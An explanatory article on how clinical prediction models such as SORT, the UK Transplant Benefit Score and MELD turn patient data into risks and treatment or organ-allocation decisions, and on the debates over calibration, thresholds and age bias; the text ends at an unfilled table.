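# Prediction models that guide surgery, medication and do-not-resuscitate orders, and how such decisions are governed

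## What is a clinical prediction model, and how does its number become a decision?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, such as age, diagnosis and blood results, to estimate the chance or size of a health outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as death within 30 days of an operation. Doctors consult these models when they decide whether to operate, which drug to give and at what dose, and whether to attempt resuscitation if a patient's heart stops. *Research on machine learning-based clinical prediction models* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the research literature at nearly 250,000 publications as of 2024.

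Many of the models that hospitals use are regressions that add up a handful of weighted patient characteristics, a sum a clinician could do on a pocket calculator. Others are far more complex. Both kinds produce a number. To turn that number into a decision, someone must also decide how high a risk has to be before treatment is worthwhile, and how free the clinician is to depart from the result.

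### From patient characteristics to a number

Linear regression predicts a quantity. It multiplies each patient characteristic (x) by a weight (b) and adds up the results:

predicted quantity = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The first term, b₀, is a starting value called the intercept. Statistical software uses past patients' records to find the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. For example, an invented formula might predict days in hospital as 2 + 0.05 × age, plus 3 for an emergency admission, so a 70-year-old emergency patient would get 2 + 3.5 + 3 = 8.5 days. Formulas for the dose of the blood thinner warfarin work this way. Laboratories also use a regression equation to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the usual measure of kidney function, from a blood test for creatinine, age and sex. Yu, Healey and colleagues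 (2024) point out in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that doctors use this simple equation to determine who is eligible for a kidney transplant and who needs a lower dose of a drug.

A weighted sum can take any value, including negative ones, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression solves this by predicting the logarithm of the odds. (Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.) If s is the weighted sum and p the risk, then

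ln(p / (1 − p)) = s, which rearranges to p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), a British model for the risk of death within 30 days of surgery, is short enough to work through by hand. Semenas, Helleberg and colleagues (2023) give its full equation in *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality*. One example patient is a 72-year-old with bowel cancer who is about to have a planned, complex bowel operation. The anaesthetist rates the patient's general health as grade III on the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) scale, where a higher grade means a sicker patient.

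| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −7.366 |
| ASA grade III | +1.411 |
| Cancer | +0.667 |
| Age 65–79 | +0.777 |
| High-risk specialty (gastrointestinal) | +0.712 |
| Most severe class of operation | +0.381 |
| Sum | −3.418 |

The odds of death are e^(−3.418), or 0.0328, and the risk is 0.0328 / 1.0328, which is 3.2%. If the same patient needed the operation urgently, the equation would add 1.657, raising the sum to −1.761 and the risk to 14.7%. Urgency multiplies every patient's odds by about 5.2, but the change in risk depends on the patient's starting risk.

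Survival regression deals with time. Studies end, and some patients drop out before anything has happened to them, so researchers often know only that a patient was still alive at the last visit. Cox regression, the usual method, makes use of these incomplete records by modelling the hazard, meaning the rate at which the event occurs among patients who have not yet had it:

hazard at time t = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

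Here h₀(t) is the hazard of a reference patient, and the exponential term scales it up or down. A patient's chance of surviving to time t is the reference patient's chance raised to the power of the exponential term, and the risk of death is one minus the result. Suppose 90% of reference patients survive five years and a patient's characteristics double the hazard. That patient's chance of survival is 0.90² = 0.81, so the risk of death is 19%, compared with 10% for the reference patient. The score that ranks patients for donor livers was developed from a Cox model.

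### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Two properties describe how well a model predicts, and a model can have either one without the other.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). If every patient who had the outcome is paired with every patient who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

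Calibration is whether predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that of patients given a 20% risk about 20% have the outcome.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 are fit and 50 are frail. Five of the fit patients and 20 of the frail ones die. Three models give the patients the following risks of death.

| Model | Risk for fit patients | Risk for frail patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed | AUC |
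|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 25 | 25 | 0.70 |
| B | 1% | 4% | 2.5 | 25 | 0.70 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |

Model B ranks patients in the same order as model A, so its AUC is identical, but the risks it predicts are ten times too low. A doctor using it to treat anyone above 10% would treat nobody. Model C is calibrated, since 25% of the patients it gives a 25% risk die, but it doesn't help a doctor choose between them.

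Real models can also rank patients well but estimate their risks inaccurately. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUC was high, at 0.91, but the predicted risks added up to only about 353 cancers, and the actual number was 23% higher.

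A model that overestimates risk can greatly increase the number of people selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test, in two million patients, of two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had 0.776, so NICE Framingham was slightly better at ranking patients by risk, but it overestimated that risk. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

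Calibration depends on the place and period as well as on the formula. Among 17,965 Swedish surgical patients, Semenas and colleagues found that SORT had an AUC of 0.91 and predicted risks close to those observed, though slightly low on average (1.2% predicted, 1.6% observed). In a New Zealand dataset with many more minor and intermediate operations, where only 0.7% of patients died, the same equation ranked patients very well but greatly overestimated their risk. Calibration can also depend on how the data are coded. The Swedish hospitals did not record degrees of urgency uniformly, so the researchers gave every non-elective operation the weight for "urgent". With the smaller weight for "expedited", the AUC stayed at 0.91 but the model underestimated deaths.

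A hospital can often correct a general error of this kind by adjusting the model's intercept. This shifts every patient's risk in the same direction and leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. If a study reports only an AUC, readers can't tell whether the model needs this correction.

### The treatment threshold

The treatment threshold is the predicted risk above which a treatment is given. It follows from a comparison of two errors. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who needed it, and H the harm of treating someone who did not. Among patients with risk p, a share p gains B from treatment and a share 1 − p suffers H. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

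p × B > (1 − p) × H

Dividing both sides gives p / (1 − p) > H / B, and hence

p > H / (H + B)

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so nobody has to measure either in absolute units. Rousson and Zumbrunn derive the same rule with different letters in *Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011), and note that the ratio is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

Clinicians use ADNEX to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%. This corresponds to H / B = 1/9, meaning that surgeons accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Van Calster and colleagues report that the thresholds clinicians in different countries considered reasonable ranged from 5% (19 unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers). Clinicians could therefore agree on a woman's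 risk and still recommend different operations.

Patients differ in the same way. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) discusses men with a raised blood marker for prostate cancer who must decide whether to have a biopsy, which is painful and carries a risk of sepsis. Suppose two of these men each have a 12% risk of high-grade cancer. One has school-age children and considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. His threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, and his risk is above it, so he should have the biopsy. The other is older, dislikes invasive procedures and doubts that early detection would help him much. He considers a missed cancer five times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. His threshold is 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%, and his risk is below it, so he should decline. Even a more accurate model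 could not set these thresholds, because they depend on how each man weighs the two harms.

A threshold therefore contains a value judgement and an assumption about how well the treatment works, even when a guideline gives only a percentage. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug's benefit equals its harm at a heart attack risk of 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. For a drug that lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. These calculations assume that the drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, and predicting who will benefit is a different task from predicting who is at risk.

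### Net benefit

Once there is a threshold, one can ask whether acting on a model beats acting without it. Net benefit answers this by counting the patients whom the model correctly selects for treatment and subtracting those it selects wrongly, at the rate of exchange that the threshold implies. For a threshold t and n patients,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

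At the 10% threshold, ADNEX selected 578 of the 894 women for advanced surgery, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. The net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44. The simplest alternatives to compare this with are advanced surgery for nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, and advanced surgery for everybody, which has a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9, or 0.43.

So a model with an AUC of 0.91 does only slightly better than operating extensively on every woman. The lead is small because nearly half of these women had cancer and the threshold is low, which makes treating everyone hard to beat, and because the model placed 20 women with cancer below the threshold. Still, at the same exchange rate, the lead is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in every 100 an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers. Whether that justifies the trouble of using the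 model is a practical question that the AUC can't answer.

A poorly calibrated model can have a lower net benefit than treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated the chance of cancer, so using it to decide whom to biopsy would have been worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The range has to come from the harms and benefits of the treatment. Some studies instead find the thresholds at which a model performs well and recommend those to patients, which Vickers and colleagues describe as a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding. Researchers also set cut-offs using statistical criteria, most commonly the Youden index, which adds the share of sick patients whom the model flags to the share of healthy patients whom it does not. The index treats missing sick patients and flagging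 healthy ones as equally important errors, which in medicine they almost never are. When Rousson and Zumbrunn applied it to data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, they got a cut-off of 0.306. As a person's own threshold moved away from that figure, using the cut-off soon became worse than treating everybody or treating nobody.

Net benefit is calculated from past records and assumes that the treatment has the effects presumed when the threshold was chosen. It does not measure what happens to patients once doctors change their behaviour. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after a hospital adopts it and still make patients' outcomes worse.

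### How firmly a score binds

The same predicted risk has very different consequences depending on how a hospital attaches it to a decision.

The loosest way to use a score is as information for a discussion. A surgeon tells the 72-year-old above that the risk of death is about 3%, and they discuss whether the operation is worth it. The clinician can also combine the score with personal judgement. *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* (Wong, Harris and colleagues, 2020) covers 22,631 operations in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. In 79% of them, the surgical team had estimated the risk by clinical assessment alone. Among these patients, the teams' estimates had an AUC of 0.89, SORT had 0.90, and a logistic regression that combined the two had 0.92. The team's estimate can change the combined risk substantially. For the patient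 with a SORT risk of 3.2%, the published coefficients give a combined risk of 0.2% if the team's estimate is below 1%, and 3.9% if it is between 5% and 10%. Wong and colleagues suggest that clinicians notice things that SORT leaves out, such as frailty and the technical difficulty of the operation.

The software can also apply a threshold to the score and display a recommended action, such as "consider antibiotics", which the clinician may accept or ignore.

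A default goes further, because the action happens unless somebody steps in. *External validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)* (Oakland, Cosentino and colleagues, 2021) cites a Royal College of Surgeons recommendation that patients with a predicted mortality of 5% or more should have a consultant surgeon and immediate critical care. Once a hospital makes this routine, the 72-year-old having a planned operation (3.2% predicted mortality) goes to an ordinary ward and the same patient having an urgent one (14.7%) goes to critical care, unless someone decides otherwise.

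The most binding use of a number is an automatic rule. If a transplant programme admits only patients whose eGFR is below a set figure, a patient just above it is not eligible, even if the kidney specialist disagrees. An allocation system that offers organs in order of score works similarly. The same eGFR can appear as information on a laboratory report, trigger a recommendation in prescribing software to reduce a dose, and determine eligibility under a transplant centre's rule.

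Moving along this scale changes whose weighing of harm and benefit counts. When the score is information, each of the two men considering a biopsy can apply his own threshold. A rule of "biopsy above 10%" would give both of them a biopsy, including the one who had good reason to refuse. Yu and colleagues describe a short but otherwise healthy 14-year-old for whom growth hormone might add a little height. The boy may think 2 cm is worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor and the company paying for the drug may well disagree. If one of them sets the threshold and the rule is automatic, the others have no say. There are still arguments for fixed rules, especially where patients compete for something scarce and equal treatment matters more than individual preference. But the firmer the rule, the more calibration matters, because people have less opportunity to notice that the predicted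 risks are wrong.

### Why regressions remain common

Medical researchers have been able to use gradient boosting and neural networks for years. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple connected units and adjusts the strength of the connections during training. Both can capture curved relationships and interactions between characteristics that a plain regression misses unless somebody adds them by hand.

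Regression is still widely used. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, a scoping review, found that 47.5% of prediction studies using public intensive-care records used logistic or linear regression, 40.0% used neural networks and 28.5% used boosting, with some studies using several methods. One reason is that more complex methods have often improved predictions little. *AI and its (mis)uses in medical research and practice*, a set of lecture slides from University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, classes logistic regression as a form of machine learning and cites a 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found that other machine learning performed no better than logistic regression for clinical prediction.

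In a more recent comparison, the complex models did slightly better. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026) used 2,480 hospital stays from four American health systems in which a ward patient's condition worsened after an early warning score raised an alert. Reviewers read each chart and recorded which treatments had been, or would have been, lifesaving. The researchers then trained models on the 1,858 stays from three of the health systems to predict the need for each of ten common treatments from about 50 kinds of measurement. They tested the models on the other 622 stays, which came from the fourth system. The AUCs below are averages over the ten treatments, weighted by how many patients needed each.

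| Model | AUC, all test patients | AUC, patients not yet on the treatment | Treatments where it was the best single model | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models combined | 0.781 | 0.743 | n/a | Good |
| Gradient boosting | 0.769 | 0.737 | 5 | Good |
| Logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.720 | 2 | Good |
| Neural network, one for all treatments | 0.749 | 0.712 | 1 | Poor |
| Neural network, one per treatment | 0.744 | 0.699 | 2 | Poor |

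Logistic regression's AUC was within 0.014 of gradient boosting's and slightly higher than those of both neural networks. The combined model was also a logistic regression, with the other models' predictions as its inputs. AUC differed much more between treatments than between methods. Averaged over the models, it was 0.866 for drugs that correct heart rhythm and 0.660 for anticoagulants. The differences between treatments probably reflect the data available. Heart rate is in the record and points directly to rhythm drugs, whereas the need for a diuretic may show on a chest X-ray that none of the models had. Some of the rankings are also uncertain, since only 29 test patients needed steroids and 36 needed anticoagulants. The study measured agreement with the chart reviewers and did not change any patient's care.

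The regression was helped by summaries of the previous 24 hours that the researchers supplied, such as the highest and lowest values and the rate of change, while the neural networks processed the measurements as a sequence. The case for neural networks is much stronger with images or raw heart tracings, where nobody can write down the useful summaries in advance, than with a table of ages, diagnoses and blood results. For such tables, regression also has practical advantages. It is less likely than a very flexible model to fit the noise in a small dataset, and a hospital can inspect its weights and recalibrate it by changing one number. According to the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, the established risk scores in heart surgery owe their position partly to their developers' attention to calibration over the years, whereas studies of newer machine learning models often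 don't report calibration.

But models with similar AUCs can give the same patient very different risks. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five types of model to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six characteristics. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. For one patient, ordinary logistic regression gave a risk of 1.1%, a neural network 1.2% and a random forest (an average over many decision trees) 0%. Ridge regression, a logistic regression that shrinks its weights to limit overfitting, gave 2.8%. A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between patients with and without the disease, gave 10%. Doctors commonly use a low threshold of 2% for this diagnosis because a missed clot can kill. Ordinary logistic regression put this patient below the threshold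 and ridge regression put the patient above it, although both models had an AUC of 0.84.

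## How do models decide who gets an operation or a donor organ?

A man considering a biopsy can compare his predicted risk with his own threshold. Allocating a donor liver requires ranking patients, because many people on the waiting list would live longer with it and usually only one of them can have it. The people who design the ranking have to decide what should give a patient higher priority.

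Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, has offered many livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with the liver than without it. American transplant programmes instead give priority to the patient in most danger of dying. Models also affect surgery less directly. A Danish hospital has used one to set how much care patients receive around an operation, and the US Medicare programme is using software to help decide whether to pay for certain procedures.

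### Need, utility and benefit

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals for an allocation scheme. Ranking by need gives the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it. Ranking by utility gives it to the patient who would live longest after the transplant. Ranking by benefit gives it to the patient whose life the transplant would extend the most. Each ranking can put a different patient first, as an invented example shows.

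| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with a transplant | Years gained | Goal that selects this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | 5 years | 4.5 | Need |
| B | 6 years | 15 years | 9 | Utility |
| C | 2 years | 13 years | 11 | Benefit |

Giving organs to the patients in greatest need is the easiest goal to explain, and doctors can predict which patients are most likely to die without a transplant. But the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards. The utility goal is to give organs to the patients expected to live longest after surgery. That means passing over the sickest patients, and doctors find survival after surgery hard to predict. The benefit goal is a compromise between the two, and it depends on both predictions being right.

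The British scheme came from a search for the best of these rules. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group set up in November 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. Statisticians simulated how each rule would have distributed the 629 livers donated in 2013 among 1,287 registrations. The results appear in NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides used to prepare transplant staff for the launch.

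| Rule | Died, or removed because their condition worsened | Years of patient survival |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement at the time | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Under the arrangement at the time, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. The working group chose to rank patients by benefit instead, which, according to the slides, would mean about 45 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. Ranking by need prevented just as many deaths in the simulation, and ranking by benefit added only 75 years (1.4%) to total survival by comparison, so need alone would have delivered nearly all of the simulated improvement.

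### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The score combines two survival regressions. One predicts how long a patient would live on the waiting list, using age, sex, the cause of the liver disease, blood results such as creatinine, bilirubin and sodium, and whether the patient is in hospital. The other predicts survival after a transplant and also uses donor characteristics such as age, diabetes and body mass index. Together they use 21 characteristics of the patient and seven of the donor, so a patient's score changes with each liver that becomes available.

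Both regressions have separate versions for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the main type of primary liver cancer. These versions used much less data. The original waiting-list model for patients with this cancer used 660 registrations, compared with 3,859 for patients without it.

Each regression produces a survival curve, which gives the chance of still being alive at every point in time. Let S₁(t) be the curve with this liver and S₀(t) the curve without a transplant. Then

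Transplant Benefit Score = area under S₁(t) − area under S₀(t), both from 0 to 5 years

The area under a survival curve is the average time that the patients it covers live within the period. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* puts survival after a first planned adult transplant at 95% after one year and 83% after five. Joining those points with straight lines gives an area of about 4.5 years. This calculation counts at most five years, or 1,826 days, for each patient, however long they live.

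When a liver becomes available from a donor who has died of brain injury, it goes first to patients in special categories, such as those whose liver has suddenly failed. If none of them can use it, the computer usually ranks the adults on the planned-surgery list by score, and the organ offering staff contact the transplant centre of the patient at the top. The centre has 45 minutes to accept or decline the liver. It can't accept the liver and then give it to another of its patients whom the doctors consider more deserving. The score therefore determines almost automatically who comes first, though clinicians can still stop the transplant from going ahead.

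A smaller group of patients has rarer conditions, called variant syndromes, for which predicted survival is a poor guide to priority. For each liver, the computer randomly chooses either the scored list or the variant list, which is ordered by waiting time. At launch, the variant list had a 3% chance of being chosen. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports that 491 of 4,910 livers (10%) went to the variant list.

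The score isn't used to allocate livers from donors whose hearts stopped before death was declared. These livers, which have about twice the risk of failing after transplant, go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. The scored list also doesn't account for transplants in the special categories or of livers that every named patient's centre declined. In the first ninety months, the list led to 2,389 of the UK's 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors, fewer than the public argument about it might suggest.

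### Why the score favours older patients

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) found in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that the benefit-based score favours older patients, even though a liver can give a 30-year-old several more decades of life. They took blood results and ages from patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, added synthetic data, and calculated what the algorithm would predict. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were sick enough to join the waiting list. The table gives medians.

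| | Ages 25–49 | Age 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant, within five years | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |
| UKELD (the older British severity score) | 56 | 56 |

The older group's score was nearly twice as high, although both groups were equally ill by UKELD. Older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to reach the same score.

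The five-year limit is one reason younger patients can rank below older ones. Suppose a 30-year-old would live two years without a transplant and 35 with one, and a 65-year-old would live one year without and 15 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 33 more years and the older one 14. But only the first five years count, and in that period the younger patient gains three years and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver.

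In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that the cap would underestimate how much younger people stood to gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the objection in their essay *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The designers set the cap at five years because they had data for that period but not for a longer one.

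The medians also show how much a second cause matters. Subtracting the first row of the table from the second gives a gain of 712 days for the younger group and 1,336 for the older, a difference of 624 days. Only 26 of those days come from survival after a transplant. The other 598 come from the prediction that older patients will die much sooner without one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm mostly measures need, because nearly everybody's predicted survival after a transplant is close to 4.5 years. This is partly because the admission rules limit the list to people whom doctors expect to live at least five years with a new liver.

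So the fairness of the ranking depends heavily on whether older patients really die that much sooner. We can't tell from the equal UKELD scores, because UKELD doesn't include age, and two patients with the same blood results may still have different chances of surviving the wait. The waiting-list data are incomplete too, because patients leave the list when they get a liver. Under the old system the sickest tended to get one first, so nobody observed how long they would have lived without it. Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and such biases may have made the predicted benefits inaccurate.

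Some critics make stronger claims than the modelling supports. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. But some younger patients in the Edinburgh data did reach high scores. A quarter of those aged 25 to 49 scored above 1,095, although three-quarters of the older group did too.

### Cancer patients with improbably good forecasts

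Cancer, like age, produced odd results. With all other details the same, changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" could increase the predicted survival without a transplant, and so lower the patient's priority. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that using separate regressions caused the problem. The cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways, and a model fitted only to them would have included that better health in its baseline. Each regression could look sensible when inspected alone, and the problem appeared only when somebody ran the same patient through both. This limits the usual argument that a regression is safe because experts can read its weights.

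In a comment below the essay, a reader disputes part of this account, citing a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues. They argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The reader adds that the old severity score was also a statistical formula, so the choice was between two algorithms. That is right, but it doesn't settle whether the new formula ranked cancer patients appropriately. NHS Blood and Transplant changed the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer.

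In September 2019, a software update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that affected how many patients appeared on the ranked list. The change took eight days to remove.

### Deaths on the waiting list, and longer waits for the young

NHS Blood and Transplant defends the change on the grounds that it saved lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that, in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival from the date of listing rose. Survival after transplantation did not get worse. Attia and colleagues note that death rates became more equal between age groups after the change.

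Later figures are less clear. In the ninety-month review, 6% to 12% of patients, depending on the period, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted transplantation in some periods under the scheme, and the supply of livers also varied. One-year survival after transplantation did not differ significantly from the year before the launch.

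All of these comparisons are between one period and another. The score and national sharing were introduced on the same day, so either could have caused a fall in deaths. A very sick patient at a centre with few local donors would have gained from national sharing even if the ranking had still used UKELD. The simulation for 2013 suggests that a need-based national ranking could have prevented as many deaths.

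Younger patients' waits for a liver grew longer relative to older patients'. Before 2018, people aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than people over 60. The gap had since widened to 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. One of the patients interviewed, Sarah Meredith, was 31 and had a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. She had been on the list for two years and had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital. She told the *Financial Times* that she had learned of the algorithm by accident. She had no way to appeal her score, and her doctors could not override it.

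If one patient can safely wait a year and another can't, a scheme that aims to prevent deaths should make the first one wait, so a longer wait does not prove that the ranking is wrong. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, made this case to BBC News, saying that the priority must be to stop people dying on the list. The transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton replied that younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which puts the eventual operation at risk, and that some die without one.

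Counting deaths also misses what the wait is like. In April 2025 seven patient organizations published a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), with patients' accounts of waiting. One, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years, had become too ill to work or do much besides sleep on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide. The organizations accept that fewer people now die waiting and that the scheme was never meant to equalize waiting times. They asked for it to consider quality of life, give more weight to years of life gained after the fifth, and use a calculation that patients can understand.

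### The review and what has changed by 2026

NHS Blood and Transplant commissioned a formal review, which reached a late draft in September 2025. Its recommendations would move the scheme away from benefit and back towards need. The account here follows PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood. The committee recommended:

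- a score based on need that goes beyond UKELD to include other clinical factors and quality of life
- an end to the use of age as an unadjusted variable
- an appeals process, to start immediately
- a simpler and more flexible design, with a calculator that shows patients and doctors how a score comes about
- one system for chronic liver disease, cancer and variant syndromes, with standard extra points for some diagnoses

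PSC Support welcomed all of this but worried about the delay before it happens. Some adjustments that the responsible committees had agreed to had still not been made after more than five years. The charity also wants local centres to keep control of livers from circulatory-death donors until a new scheme has proved fair, because doctors have used these livers to help patients whose scores keep them waiting.

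The committee had finished by the end of 2025, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. The old score was still in place in July 2026, when *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* described it as the current method for planned transplants from brain-death donors.

Redesigning the score around need will not settle the dispute over age. If older patients do die sooner than younger patients with the same UKELD score, a need score that omits age will underestimate their risk, and some of them will die waiting. If the current model exaggerates that difference, keeping age in the score will continue to harm younger patients. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another. Better data on survival without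 a transplant would at least show how large that trade-off is. Narayanan and colleagues suggest instead deciding openly what mix of ages among recipients would be fair and designing the algorithm to produce it. They are less keen on simply removing age, because other variables can act as proxies for it.

### The American alternative: rank by urgency

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) began as a way to predict three-month survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins around the liver. Researchers published it in 2000, and the United States began using it to allocate livers in 2002, according to *The Impact of the MELD Score on Liver Transplant Allocation and Results*. The original version uses three blood test results: creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; bilirubin, which rises when the liver can't clear waste; and the international normalized ratio (INR),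 which rises when blood is slow to clot.

MELD = 10 × [0.957 × ln(creatinine) + 0.378 × ln(bilirubin) + 1.120 × ln(INR) + 0.643]

A patient with a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dl, a bilirubin of 4.0 mg/dl and an INR of 1.8 scores 10 × (0.663 + 0.524 + 0.658 + 0.643), or about 25. Doubling the creatinine would raise the score by nearly seven points. Each additional ten points multiplies the predicted hazard of death by about 2.7.

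The current version, MELD 3.0, adds sodium, albumin and sex. It doesn't use age or predict how long the patient will live after the operation. In Attia and colleagues' Edinburgh data, the median MELD 3.0 score was 18 in both age groups, so the American formula would not have given the older group priority.

| | Transplant Benefit Score | MELD |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranks by | Days of life gained within five years | Danger of death without a transplant, over about three months |
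| Inputs | 21 patient and 7 donor characteristics | 3 blood results at first; now also sodium, albumin and sex |
| Uses age | Yes | No |
| Depends on the donor | Yes | No |
| If the score misjudges a patient | No appeal; the review recommended one | The programme can ask a national board for an exception |

The exception process matters because any short formula leaves things out. A patient with a small liver cancer may have nearly normal blood results and still need a transplant before the tumour spreads. An American programme can ask for an exception from the National Liver Review Board, whose members are transplant doctors from around the country. If they refuse, UNOS's *Further enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* provides for an appeal to nine randomly selected members. (UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, is a non-profit that has long run the American system.) This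 process restores some clinical judgement, but it also means that a persuasive application can affect who gets a liver.

Giving livers to the sickest patients first can worsen survival after transplantation. In the United States, waiting-list mortality fell by 3.5% after MELD was introduced, and early survival after transplantation held steady even though recipients were sicker, according to *The Optimum Level of MELD to Minimize the Mortality on Liver Transplantation*. Results were worse in Germany, where donors are scarcer. At one German centre, five-year survival after transplantation dropped from 79.9% for patients treated in 2005 to 60.3% for those treated in 2012, and *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* found no significant fall in waiting-list deaths. The organ shortage worsened over the same years, so MELD may not be the only cause. Still, when livers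 are very scarce, a rule that always picks the sickest patient can delay transplants until patients are nearly too ill to benefit. Britain's reviewers will have to guard against this as they return to prioritising need.

### Adjusting the care around an operation

A prediction can also change the care of a patient whose operation is already going ahead. AID-SURG, a Danish model, estimates the chance that a patient will die within a year of surgery for colorectal cancer. Doctors use the estimate to decide how intensively to prepare the patient and how closely to follow the recovery. Patients at low risk get a standard pathway, and staff spend extra time on those at higher risk.

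Rosen, Ose and colleagues (2025) described the project in *Clinical implementation of an AI-based prediction model for decision support for patients undergoing colorectal cancer surgery*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They developed the model from national registry records of 18,403 patients, and it had an AUC of 0.79 in validation. They then compared patients whose care followed the model with earlier patients who had received standard care.

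| Outcome | Standard care | Model-guided care | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
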